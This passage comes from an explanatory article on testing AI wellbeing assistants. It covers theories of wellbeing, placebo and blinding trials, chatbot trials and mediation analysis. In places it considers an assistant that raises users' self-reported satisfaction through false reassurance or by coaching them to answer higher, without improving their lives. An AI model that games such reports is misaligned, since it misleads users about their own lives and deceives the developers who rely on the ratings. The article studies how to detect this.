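The list is less helpful when the new aim is also worthwhile. A runner who takes up swimming after an injury has adapted to circumstances too, and few people would call that a loss. For the new gardener, an objective-list theorist would have to compare the value of gardening with the value of a more senior job, and ask whether the assistant respected the user's autonomy. Critics also find it elitist to count something as good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise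 in which the listed goods benefit people only if they also bring pleasure or satisfy desires. On that view, knowing the truth about a failing marriage might not benefit someone if it only made them miserable.

### One graph, different credit

The table gives each theory's likely verdict on the four cases.

| Theory | Corrected belief | False reassurance | Selective account | New aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
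| Hedonism | Gain | Gain while it lasts | Gain while it lasts | Gain |
| Desire theory (Success Theory) | Gain | Little gain, or a loss | Little gain | Depends on which desires count |
| Simple life satisfaction | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Authentic happiness (Sumner) | Gain | No gain if the truth would end the satisfaction | Gain if the setbacks wouldn't change it | Gain if autonomous |
| Objective list | Gain | Mixed | Mixed | Depends on the aim and the persuasion |

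The theories agree on the first case but disagree on the other three, and these disagreements affect the size of the reward. Suppose the false reassurance improves the user's feelings by as much as it raises their answer, from 6 to 7. A hedonist would credit the assistant with the full 1.0. If the user mainly wanted a good marriage and an honest account of it, a supporter of the Success Theory would say that wellbeing stayed at 6 at best, so the assistant earns nothing.

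These two people can draw the same arrows from the action to the belief and from the belief to the answer, and they can agree on every measurement. A larger experiment would give them a more precise estimate of how much the belief raises the answer, but it wouldn't show whether the rise counts as wellbeing. They can't settle that with a causal graph, because they need a theory of wellbeing to determine where the belief belongs in it.

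A developer who would rather not choose between the theories could reward only changes that are gains under all of them. Of the four cases, only the corrected belief clearly qualifies, and even there the size of the gain may differ between theories. The developer would also need to know whether the beliefs the assistant encouraged were true, which can't be learned from users' answers. And the assistant would get no reward for helping someone give up a hopeless ambition, although a good therapist sometimes does that.

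## What do blinded and placebo-controlled trials show about reports?

Patients who expect a treatment to work often report that it has worked, whether or not it affected their illness. Medical researchers have spent decades designing trials to deal with this. Many trials of treatments for pain, nausea or low mood depend on patients' descriptions of their own condition, called patient-reported outcomes. An answer about life satisfaction is the same kind of report.

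A treatment can raise the report (Y) by acting on the body and so improving the patient's wellbeing (W), or by changing what the patient expects. The expectation may then make the patient feel better, or it may change only the report (through Z).

### Which arrow does each design cut?

Blinding keeps people from knowing which treatment a patient receives. If patients don't know, their expectations can't depend on which treatment they got. They may still hope to get better, but those on the real drug have no more reason to hope than the others. If doctors and nurses don't know, they can't encourage one group more than the other or otherwise base their care on the treatment. If someone else scores the outcome, blinding that person keeps knowledge of the treatment from affecting their judgement, though the score may still depend on what the patient says.

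Patients can usually tell what they are getting unless the comparison looks the same. Drug trials therefore use a placebo, such as a pill without the active ingredient, and trials of procedures use a sham control, which imitates the treatment without the part that researchers think works. Patients can still use side effects to work out which one they got. If a drug dries the mouth, patients whose mouths stay moist may guess that they got the placebo. Researchers sometimes use an active placebo, which also dries the mouth but doesn't treat the illness, so that this side effect doesn't shape patients' expectations.

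A no-treatment arm is a group that gets neither the treatment nor an imitation. It shows how much people improve anyway, although it doesn't block any causal path. Researchers need that baseline before they can say what a placebo does. *Placebos in clinical care* explains that Henry Beecher's 1955 review, *The Powerful Placebo*, made the mistake of measuring how much patients on placebo improved without comparing them with untreated patients. In one of his trials, all nine soldiers given methadone reported satisfactory pain relief, as did two of the nine given a placebo, but those two might have felt better without it.

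The balanced placebo design has four groups. Researchers tell half the participants that they are getting the drug and the other half that they aren't, but in each half only some people get it. Because what participants are told doesn't depend on what they receive, researchers can measure the effect of the drug, the effect of the belief, and whether either effect changes the other. The design requires lying to participants, which is hard to justify with sick people, and researchers have mostly used it with substances such as alcohol, caffeine and nicotine.

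### Four conditions in one asthma trial

Asthma lets researchers compare patients' reports with a physical measurement, because a simple breathing test shows how open the airways are. Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011), in *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, recruited 46 patients whose breathing had improved by at least 12% when they knowingly took albuterol, a drug that widens the airways. The 39 who completed the study came to the hospital 12 times. In each block of four visits, spaced 3 to 7 days apart, they received an albuterol inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no intervention, one per visit in random order.

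At each visit, staff measured how much air the patient could force out in one second, then repeated the test every 20 minutes for two hours. Patients also said whether they thought the treatment was genuine and rated their improvement from 0 (none) to 10 (complete), a score the researchers converted into a percentage.

| Condition | Improvement in lung function | Visits with at least 12% improvement | Self-rated improvement | Patients who thought the treatment was genuine |
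|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 20.1% | 77% | 50% | 73% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 24% | 45% | 66% |
| Sham acupuncture | 7.3% | 20% | 46% | 85% |
| No intervention | 7.1% | 18% | 21% | not applicable |

Only albuterol improved lung function more than no intervention did. But patients rated the two placebos almost as highly as the drug, and the difference between the inhalers could easily be due to chance. Compared with no intervention, albuterol raised self-rated improvement by 29 percentage points and the placebo inhaler raised it by 24. A system rewarded for raising these ratings could earn more than four-fifths of the reward albuterol would earn, without improving lung function.

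It's less clear why patients gave those ratings. Wechsler and colleagues consider two explanations, that expecting to improve affected the ratings or that patients wanted to please the investigators. They think the second unlikely because patients also reported some improvement after no intervention, when a wish to please would have led them to report none. This isn't convincing, because a polite patient has a reason to praise a treatment but no such reason after receiving none, which fits the pattern in the table. Wechsler and colleagues also write that patients "overwhelmingly" reported no improvement after no intervention, even though the average reported improvement was 21%.

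The unchanged lung function also doesn't show whether patients felt better, since people can breathe more comfortably without moving more air. *Is nebulized saline a placebo in COPD?* describes an experiment in which patients with chronic lung disease inhaled a salt-water mist from one of two nebulizer systems. With the active system, average breathlessness fell from 3.9 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, although lung function did not improve. With the placebo system, it fell only from 3.5 to 3.3, a change that could be due to chance. The mist may have helped in some way that the breathing test doesn't measure.

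The asthma study was a small pilot of short-term effects. Its rating scale was new, couldn't record worsening, and wasn't used before each treatment, so nobody knows how breathless the patients felt to begin with. The study clearly shows that reports can fail to distinguish a working drug from a placebo, but the patients may still have felt better.

### Placebos against no treatment

Many other trials have included both a placebo group and an untreated group. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2022) analysed 202 of them in *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, a systematic review of evidence from 2010 or earlier. They found that placebos improved the average outcome by 0.23 standard deviations in the 158 trials that measured outcomes on a continuous scale, which included 10,525 patients. A standard deviation measures how widely patients' scores are spread, and an effect of 0.2 is conventionally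 considered small.

According to the same review's abstract, the effect of placebo was 0.26 when patients reported the outcome themselves and 0.13 when an observer did. It was 0.28 for pain and 0.25 for nausea. The estimates for asthma (0.35) and phobias (0.63) were larger but very uncertain. But when outcomes were recorded only as improved or not improved, the average effect was about the same for patients' and observers' reports, so the review doesn't show that placebos affect only what patients say.

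The averages also combine very different results. Four acupuncture trials by overlapping groups of researchers found that sham treatment reduced pain by 0.68 standard deviations, while three other pain trials found a reduction of only 0.13. Placebos had larger effects in trials that didn't tell patients they might get one. A plausible reason is that patients expect less from a treatment they know may be a placebo.

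Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche conclude that placebos have no important clinical effects in general, but can influence patients' reports in some settings, especially of pain and nausea. They add that it is "difficult to distinguish patient-reported effects of placebo from biased reporting". *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* reviews trials in which placebos improved physical measurements, which patients don't report themselves, but not biochemical ones. At least some placebo effects therefore seem to involve more than a change in what patients report.

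### Do patients exaggerate when they know?

If expectations affect reports, trials should find larger benefits when patients know what they are getting. In *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014) found 12 trials, with 3,869 patients in total, that had randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded version of the same comparison. On average, lack of blinding exaggerated the treatment's effect on patients' reports by 0.56 standard deviations.

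All 12 trials tested complementary or alternative treatments. Ten tested acupuncture, and their average exaggeration was 0.63. The other two tested distant healing and the herb echinacea, and their average was 0.17 and could have been zero. Two of the 12 trials also had blinded observers score the outcome, and those scores showed no sign of exaggeration.

Knowing which group they were in also changed what patients did. Control patients who knew they weren't getting the treatment were 1.79 times as likely to drop out as blinded control patients. They also seemed more likely to use other treatments, which could affect their health as well as their answers.

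Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) expected to confirm that blinding affects estimated treatment effects, and were surprised when they didn't. Their MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, used 142 meta-analyses, each of which pooled blinded and unblinded trials of a similar treatment. They divided the odds ratio (which compares the odds of an outcome in a trial's two groups) from the unblinded trials by the odds ratio from the blinded ones. A result below 1 meant that unblinded trials made treatments look better.

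For patient-reported outcomes, the estimate for blinding patients was 0.91, with a 95% credible interval from 0.61 to 1.34. This is compatible with considerable exaggeration, no exaggeration, or understatement. Only 33 of the 132 trials in this comparison had blinded their patients. Excluding trials with unclear blinding changed the estimate to 1.10, again with a wide interval. For blinding the observers who scored subjective outcomes, the estimate was 1.01.

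Imprecision doesn't fully explain the disagreement with the earlier study. On a standard conversion, the estimate of 0.91 corresponds to an exaggeration of about 0.05 standard deviations, and the lower end of the interval, 0.61, to about 0.27. Even that larger figure is about half the 0.56 that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found, though it fits their two trials without acupuncture.

The kind of treatment probably explains much of the difference. Two-thirds of the meta-analyses behind the 0.91 were about drugs, and many of their trials compared the treatment with standard care or another active treatment. An unblinded patient who gets a different pill may not be very disappointed. In the acupuncture trials, some patients received repeated attention from a practitioner while others got nothing. Ten of the 12 trials had told patients that the study compared two real treatments with no treatment,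 although one of the two was a sham. Patients in both needle groups could therefore be sure they were being treated, which would increase the contrast with the untreated group.

MetaBLIND also compared different trials, which can differ in more than blinding. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that unblinded trials may more often take place in ordinary clinical practice, where treatments tend to work less well. That would hide some of the exaggeration. Porzsolt and Becker (2020) object in a reply to the choice of meta-analyses. Reviewers who think blinding matters may refuse to pool blinded and unblinded trials. If so, MetaBLIND would mostly have included topics where reviewers thought it didn't matter. This could well bias the result, though Porzsolt and Becker don't show how many meta-analyses it affected.

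Larger collections of evidence suggest that trials without adequate patient blinding exaggerate effects slightly on average. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of blinding. They combined the four that examined patient blinding and found a ratio of 0.85, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.96, but rated their certainty as low. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* examined 540 trials of dental and other oral treatments and found that effects were larger by 0.12 in trials with inadequate patient blinding.

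However, the average across all of medicine is a poor guide to any one treatment. Unblinded patients have little reason to answer differently when a trial compares two similar pills. They have much more reason to when it compares a treatment involving hours of personal attention with no treatment, and a trial of a wellbeing assistant is closer to that.

### An imitation heart procedure

Blinding can also show that patients' reports reflect a real benefit. Cardiologists treat angina, chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries, by inserting a stent to hold the artery open. In the ORBITA trial, which Rasha Al-Lamee and colleagues published in 2017, 200 patients received either a stent or a sham procedure. All were sedated and wore headphones, and the sham group stayed on the table for at least 15 minutes so that the length of the procedure wouldn't reveal which one they had received. Six weeks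 later, the stent group could exercise for 28 seconds longer than before and the sham group for 12 seconds longer, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The patients in ORBITA were taking several angina medicines, which may have left little for the stent to improve. ORBITA-2, published in 2023 by the same research group, took 301 patients off these medicines and had them record their chest pain daily on a smartphone. After 12 weeks, the average symptom score was 2.9 with a stent and 5.6 with the sham, where lower is better. The stent group could also exercise for about a minute longer.

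Unlike the asthma patients' reports, these patients' reports differed between the real treatment and the imitation. This may be partly because whether one had chest pain today is a more definite question than how much one has improved, and so leaves less room for expectations to affect the answer. Neither ORBITA trial had an untreated group, so we can't tell from them how much the sham procedure itself affected the reports.

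### When patients can tell

A sham treatment works as a control only if patients can't recognise it. In the asthma trial, patients believed the placebo inhaler was real almost as often as they believed the real one was. Psychedelic drugs and MDMA are much harder to imitate, because they noticeably alter perception or mood within hours.

Jennifer Mitchell and colleagues published the second large trial of MDMA with psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder in 2023. The trial had 104 patients, and the control group received the same therapy with an inactive placebo. Symptom scores fell by 23.7 points in the MDMA group and by 14.8 in the placebo group. When the researchers asked patients afterwards which they had received, 94% of the MDMA group and 75% of the placebo group guessed correctly.

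Some patients might have guessed correctly because they had recovered, so a high rate of correct guesses doesn't by itself prove that expectations caused the difference. But MDMA's immediate effects are an obvious clue to who received it. Patients who recognised them could expect to recover, while patients who felt nothing unusual could conclude they hadn't received the treatment they had hoped for. Both reactions would widen the gap between the groups. The people who scored the symptoms didn't know who had received MDMA, but they relied on what the patients told them, so blinding them couldn't remove the effect of the patients' expectations.

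In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance that suggested comparing psychedelics with very low doses or with other drugs that imitate some of their effects. These would serve as active placebos, but a dose strong enough to fool patients may also treat them. Australia has allowed authorised psychiatrists to prescribe MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder since July 2023, but in June 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 2 that the evidence did not show MDMA therapy to be effective. That August the agency declined to approve it and asked for another large trial. Concerns included unblinding and gaps in the safety data.

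Psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, raises the same problem. In June 2025 the company Compass Pathways announced that a single dose had reduced depression scores by 3.6 points more than an inactive placebo after six weeks. Patients could probably tell the two apart just as easily.

### Pain or pain ratings?

Researchers can use brain imaging to look for an effect of placebos before the patient answers. In *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data*, Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues (2021) pooled scans from 20 studies in which 603 healthy volunteers received equally painful stimuli with and without a placebo treatment. As *Pandora's Box* summarises the results, placebo treatment reduced activity during pain in the insula and parts of the thalamus, among other regions, and increased it in frontal and parietal regions.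 Some of these regions process signals from harmful stimuli (nociception), and others are involved in emotion and decisions.

These changes happened during the painful stimulus, so it's unlikely that volunteers felt the same pain and gave a lower number just to be polite. But a brain region involved in decisions might help determine how much something hurts, how much it matters, or what to say about it, and activity in the region doesn't show which.

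*Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes* reports a later experiment with 392 people that separates some of these possibilities. The placebo clearly lowered pain ratings. It did not reduce a pattern of brain activity that tracks nociception, but it did reduce another that reflects contributions to pain beyond the strength of the stimulus. People whose ratings fell more also showed larger brain changes.

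The placebo therefore seems to have changed how people evaluated the incoming signal without changing the signal itself. The relief can still be real, because how bad a pain feels depends partly on how the person evaluates it. The change may also depend on how the expectation arose. *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo* compares 147 people who were only told that a treatment would help with 268 who had also learned this from experience, and reports that the two kinds of placebo effect involve different brain activity.

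Pain is unusually well suited to this research because the experimenter can hold the heat or pressure constant while changing what people expect. Nobody can hold a person's wellbeing constant in the same way, and no known brain pattern could play the role for wellbeing that the nociceptive signal plays for pain.

### Bias or benefit?

Blinding leaves expectations in place but makes them equal across groups. Suppose that in the worked example some users get help with their sleep and others get a convincing imitation, and that believing in the programme adds 0.4 to everyone's answer. The two groups will then report 6.9 and 6.4. The difference of 0.5 is the effect of the sleep help, whether the 0.4 from belief reflects a better mood or just a more generous answer.

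Even this subtraction is valid only if the effects of belief and treatment are additive. Wechsler and colleagues describe a trial of 610 asthma patients in which an optimistic description of the treatment improved reported symptoms in patients given a placebo, but not in those given the drug. Neither group's lung function changed. If expectations affect one group more than the other, the difference between the groups is not the effect the drug would have on its own.

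Blinding also removes only the effect that runs through people's beliefs about which treatment they are getting. If the treatment itself teaches people to answer differently, as coaching does in the worked example, they learn this whether or not they know which group they are in. If a blinded trial compared coaching with an imitation that left out this lesson, the estimated effect of coaching would still include the 0.9 that came through Z.

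The trials don't show whether expectation changes how patients feel or only how they rate it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured the bias from unblinded patients in 12 trials, and in ten of them the calculation is essentially a comparison of the sham group with the untreated group. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche made the same comparison in their review of placebos and called the result a placebo effect. If the people who got sham acupuncture really hurt less, the 0.56 difference is mostly a benefit, at least on a hedonist view of wellbeing. If they hurt as much as before but gave a lower number, it is a bias, and their ratings would be the same in both cases.

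## Can an AI assistant's effect on wellbeing be tested blind?

To test an AI assistant blind, researchers need a sham assistant, which is harder to make than a dummy pill. When users talk to an assistant, they will probably notice some of the things that might help them, such as warmth or good advice. Researchers don't seem to have settled on a standard sham. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026), a plan for reviewing the controls that trials have used so far, came out only recently.

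### Four possible shams

The easiest sham to build is a neutral chatbot that talks about something else. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had most participants talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships, while a control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Both groups therefore got the same attention and the same novelty, which *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* names as a possible reason for the benefits people report from chatbots. But people who discuss hobbies in a study that keeps asking about their wellbeing may guess that they are in the control group. The topic also affects what they are thinking about when they answer the wellbeing questions.

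An older kind of chatbot can serve as the control for a newer one. *Safety and User Experience* describes a two-week double-blind trial of Woebot, a self-help chatbot for mood and anxiety. Of the 160 participants, 81 used a version with generative AI and 79 used one that followed fixed rules. Because both were versions of the same product, a newcomer might not know which one they had, though someone used to modern chatbots could probably recognise scripted replies. Users may also report higher wellbeing because they like the newer version better. If both versions help people equally, the comparison will show no benefit.

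Researchers can also remove only the feature they think affects wellbeing. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of one language model, made by adjusting its internal activity, that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each participant talked to only one version and couldn't compare it with the others, but users of the warmer versions still saw the AI as more of a friend, by about 14 points out of 100. Some versions could also remember earlier conversations, and users rated their memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for versions that couldn't. Even without that memory, the warmer versions seemed more personalised. It is therefore hard to hide one feature, because users notice some differences and imagine others.

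The last option is to give every group the same model but a different description of it. Users can't work out their group from the model's behaviour, although they may not believe the description. Any difference between the groups' answers must stem from what they were told. This design measures the effect of expectations but can't show whether the assistant itself works.

### Waiting lists, journals and word games

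Many trials have used no sham. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Some got Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with daily reminders for four weeks and optional use for another four. The others went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group at both four and eight weeks.

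A change in how people reported their symptoms could produce this result on its own. Everyone knew whether they were getting the treatment, and people on a waiting list have little reason to expect to feel better. Therabot users spent more than six hours with it on average. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), they said they could trust it about as much as a mental health professional, so some may have wanted to make it look good. Their symptoms may well have improved, but the comparison could look the same if they hadn't. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control.

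*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing app called Flourish for six weeks. Users reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations in week 4 and 0.33 in week 6. Novelty should wear off, so the growing gap counts somewhat against novelty as the explanation. But in Hróbjartsson and colleagues' trials, most of them of acupuncture, patients who knew which group they were in exaggerated their reports by 0.56 standard deviations, which is more than the gap in week 6. Unless the control group expected as much improvement as the Flourish users did, expectations could account for the whole difference.

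*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) makes a closer comparison. Everyone first wrote a response, but only one group then got replies from a chatbot and continued the conversation. That group reported better wellbeing in the moment than the group that only wrote. The replies may have cheered people up, which a hedonist would count as a small gain. A friendly exchange just before the question could also make someone's answer more generous.

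*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Participants knew which activity they had been assigned, but here the lack of blinding makes the result more convincing, because if enthusiasm for Replika had inflated the answers, its users should have looked better off.

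A companion might also make people want more company and so rate the same friendships lower, which could hide a benefit. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support than the players after one and two weeks (about 1.9 compared with 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5), but not after three. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

Another of its results looks more like an effect on reporting. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71, but they did not score significantly better on a separate questionnaire about their social lives. A user who is fond of the chatbot can credit it with helping even if their friendships haven't changed. On day 7, people who attributed humanlike qualities to the word games also reported more benefit from the games, which suggests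 that part of the correlation comes from how people fill in questionnaires.

*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, reanalysed 36,027 conversational turns from 52 of the Replika users. How much they liked the chatbot did not correlate with their wellbeing. Users who spoke of it in closer terms or disparaged themselves tended to like it more, while a largely different set of signs of distress was associated with worsening loneliness, self-esteem and social health. With 52 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.27 to be statistically significant, so there could still be a modest link. Participants supplied both the preferences and the wellbeing scores, so the thesis compares two kinds of self-report. Its findings are a good reason not to substitute satisfaction with a chatbot for wellbeing questions, but they don't show that the answers to those questions were accurate.

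### Comparing chatbots with chatbots

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Average loneliness fell slightly, but every group used a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays could explain the fall. A tendency to give more cheerful answers in later surveys could also explain it.

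When the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, people using either voice were slightly less lonely than people using text. This adjustment undermines the random assignment, because the voices made people talk for longer (about 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text). People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, and loneliness may lead people to chat more.

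*Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* objects that the main comparison group for topics could choose freely what to discuss, including personal matters. It argues that non-personal conversations would be a better placebo. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which reports on a trial with the same nine-group design, supports the objection. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations in the personal group, 9.6% in the free-choice group and almost none in the non-personal group.

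Among the advice trial's 2,302 participants, those who had just received personal advice reported lower wellbeing. Two to three weeks later they were no better or worse off than the hobby group, although about 76% said they had followed the advice. The temporary fall could be a change in how people reported their wellbeing, not in wellbeing itself. People who have spent 20 minutes on their relationship problems probably still have them in mind when they rate their wellbeing, much as Gallup's respondents had politics in mind.

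Luettgau and colleagues also compared advice from a model that had access to the participant's personal details with advice from one that didn't. Participants who received the personalized advice later reported higher wellbeing. Both groups had discussed their problems, so the topic can't explain the difference. It might be due to better advice or to the participants' impression that the model had taken an interest in them.

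The trial with five versions of one model comes closest to using a good sham. Its 2,028 British participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Warmer versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but the advantage shrank over the month. At the end, users of warm and cold versions had the same emotional health on average (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). If fondness for a warm AI makes people answer more favourably, that should have added to any real benefit, so a large one is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. People who discussed emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. A month of attention to their problems may have made them feel slightly worse, or only answer as if they did.

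### Checking the answers against something else

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether people's behaviour matched what they said. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. The 44% who did so had rated their sadness about conversations ending at 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for the others. Overall, users of warm versions reported more sadness than users of cold ones but were not significantly more likely to say goodbye. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions and also fairly common with the coldest one. They are therefore better evidence that people differed in sadness than that warmth increased it. They also reflect attachment, which isn't the same as wellbeing.

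In *When AI Colludes* (2026), a viewpoint article in JMIR Mental Health, the psychiatrist Hina Tahseen says developers should assess the reliability of self-reports as a separate part of data quality. Psychiatrists already compare what patients say with observation, accounts from other people and the usual course of the illness, because a patient who faces detention may play down psychotic symptoms and one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate distress. Tahseen calls it "collusion" to accept an unreliable account without such checks, whether or not the patient is dishonest. She argues that AI systems do something structurally similar when training rewards agreement with users and nothing corroborates what users say.

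One of Tahseen's proposals is a written scheme that sets out when raters should expect a reply to challenge a user's account rather than affirm it. Developers would publish how often raters agree and compare the model's behaviour before and after training on these ratings. Tahseen presents this as a concept that still needs testing. It addresses a somewhat different problem, because the distortions she describes mostly come from illness or the patient's situation, whereas an assistant can itself make a reliable witness less reliable. A single check before the trial therefore isn't enough. A wellbeing trial could follow her advice by repeatedly asking friends or relatives who don't use the assistant how the participant is doing, though they may still repeat what the participant tells them.

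### Varying the assistant and the expectation

A better trial would vary what the assistant does separately from what users expect of it. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) used this kind of design with 263 adults taking online cognitive behavioural therapy. Participants received written feedback either from a human or from an AI, with a psychologist reviewing the AI's text. The researchers told each participant either that a human had written the feedback or that an AI had, which was true for some and false for others. This is close to the balanced placebo design and can separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of its label. However, occasional written feedback is easier to mislabel than months of live conversation.

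For a wellbeing assistant, researchers could randomly assign people to the assistant or a sham, and independently give them a hopeful or a modest description of it. They might be able to do this without lying, by telling one group about the improvements in the Therabot trial and the other about the lack of lasting benefit in the advice trial. Researchers should ask everyone early how much they expect to improve, since later expectations will partly reflect how people already feel.

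Suppose that the hopeful description adds 0.4 to everyone's answer in the worked example. The average reports would then be:

| Version | Modest description | Hopeful description |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Help | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Coach | 7.0 | 7.4 |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of the description, and comparing the rows gives the effect of each version. The table would also show whether a hopeful description made more difference to one version than to another, which an ordinary blinded trial can't show. But as with a blinded trial, researchers using this design would still attribute the full 1.0 to coaching and couldn't tell whether the 0.4 was a better mood or a more generous answer.

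If developers suspected the assistant of coaching people to give higher ratings, they could add a version to the test that never discusses how people rate their lives. Any drop in the ratings would show how much those discussions had contributed, though some of the discussions might also have improved people's lives. The developers would also have to know which parts of the conversation to remove, and an assistant that learned to raise scores through trial and error might do it through many small habits that nobody has identified.

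## Can statistical analysis split an effect on reports from an effect on wellbeing?

Causal mediation analysis is a set of methods for estimating how much of an effect passes through a particular variable, called the mediator. For example, if a trial finds that giving up smoking prevents heart attacks, statisticians may ask how much of the benefit comes from lower blood pressure, which is the mediator. On the path A→W→Y, the mediator is wellbeing. If these methods worked for wellbeing, a developer could run an ordinary randomized trial of an assistant and calculate how much of the rise in reported wellbeing came from a real improvement in people's lives.

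### Reports from two worlds at once

Mediation analysis has a notation for the imaginary report that determines a system's credit. Let a be the action and a* the baseline, in which the system does nothing. W(a) is the wellbeing the person would have under the action. Y(a*, W(a)) is the report they would give if the system did nothing but their wellbeing were still W(a). This is a nested counterfactual, because it puts the wellbeing from one imagined situation inside another.

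James Robins and Sander Greenland used such quantities in 1992 to divide an effect into parts. Pearl called these parts natural direct and indirect effects in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a paper he first presented in 2001. For coaching in the worked example, they are as follows.

| Effect | Definition | Value for coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(a, W(a)) − Y(a*, W(a*)) | 7.0 − 6.0 = 1.0 |
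| Natural direct | Y(a, W(a*)) − Y(a*, W(a*)) | 6.9 − 6.0 = 0.9 |
| Natural indirect | Y(a*, W(a)) − Y(a*, W(a*)) | 6.1 − 6.0 = 0.1 |

Confusingly, the 0.9 that coaching adds through the reporting process counts as a direct effect, because a direct effect is any effect that bypasses the mediator, which here is wellbeing. The effect through wellbeing, which is the one coaching should get credit for, is called the indirect effect.

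Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients on the drug take aspirin, which may also affect their disease. To find the indirect effect, a doctor would withhold the drug but give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. The doctor can't know that amount without giving the patient the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. Similarly, nobody can observe a user who has never had coaching but has the wellbeing that coaching would bring.

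### The mediation formula

Pearl showed that under certain assumptions researchers can still calculate the average indirect effect, using two groups of people:

natural indirect effect = Σ E[Y | a*, w] × (P(w | a) − P(w | a*))

The sum runs over every level of wellbeing, w. The first term is the average report of people in the control group at that level. The bracket is the difference between the treated and control groups in the share of people at that level.

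Suppose lives are either good or poor, and people answer either "satisfied" or "dissatisfied". In the control group, which doesn't have the assistant, half the people have good lives. Of these, 80% say they are satisfied, compared with 30% of those with poor lives, so 55% of the group say so overall. In the group with the assistant, 60% have good lives. If they answered as the control group does, 60% would say they were satisfied (60% × 80% + 40% × 30%), so the effect through wellbeing is 5 percentage points. If 75% of them actually say they are satisfied, the total effect is 20 points, and the other 15 come from a change in how people answer.

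*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four assumptions behind this calculation. Two are that nothing else explains the link between the action and wellbeing, or between the action and the report. Random assignment satisfies both. The third is that researchers have accounted for everything that affects both wellbeing and the report. For example, a cheerful temperament could make someone's life go better and make their answers more generous, so researchers would need to measure it and adjust for it.

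Adjustment doesn't generally work if the assistant itself changes a shared cause of wellbeing and the report. Andrews and Didelez (2020) explain in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that researchers usually can't recover the natural effects in this case, even if they have measured the shared cause. For example, if a wellbeing assistant makes users more hopeful, they may apply for better jobs, which improves their lives, and they may also rate the same life more generously. Months of conversation offer many chances for this. Farquhar and colleagues, who want to reward agents for path-specific effects, note that experiments can't identify those effects beyond a single time step.

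The remaining assumption is that the report someone would give without the action, at any fixed level of wellbeing, is statistically independent of the wellbeing they would have with the action. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls this assumption the most controversial. No dataset contains both that report and that wellbeing for the same person, because the person either receives the action or doesn't. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, show that researchers couldn't test the assumption even if they could set both the action and the mediator to any values they liked. They would have to coach a user, return them to exactly their earlier state, and then observe them without coaching, but nobody can make the user forget having learned that contented people answer 8.

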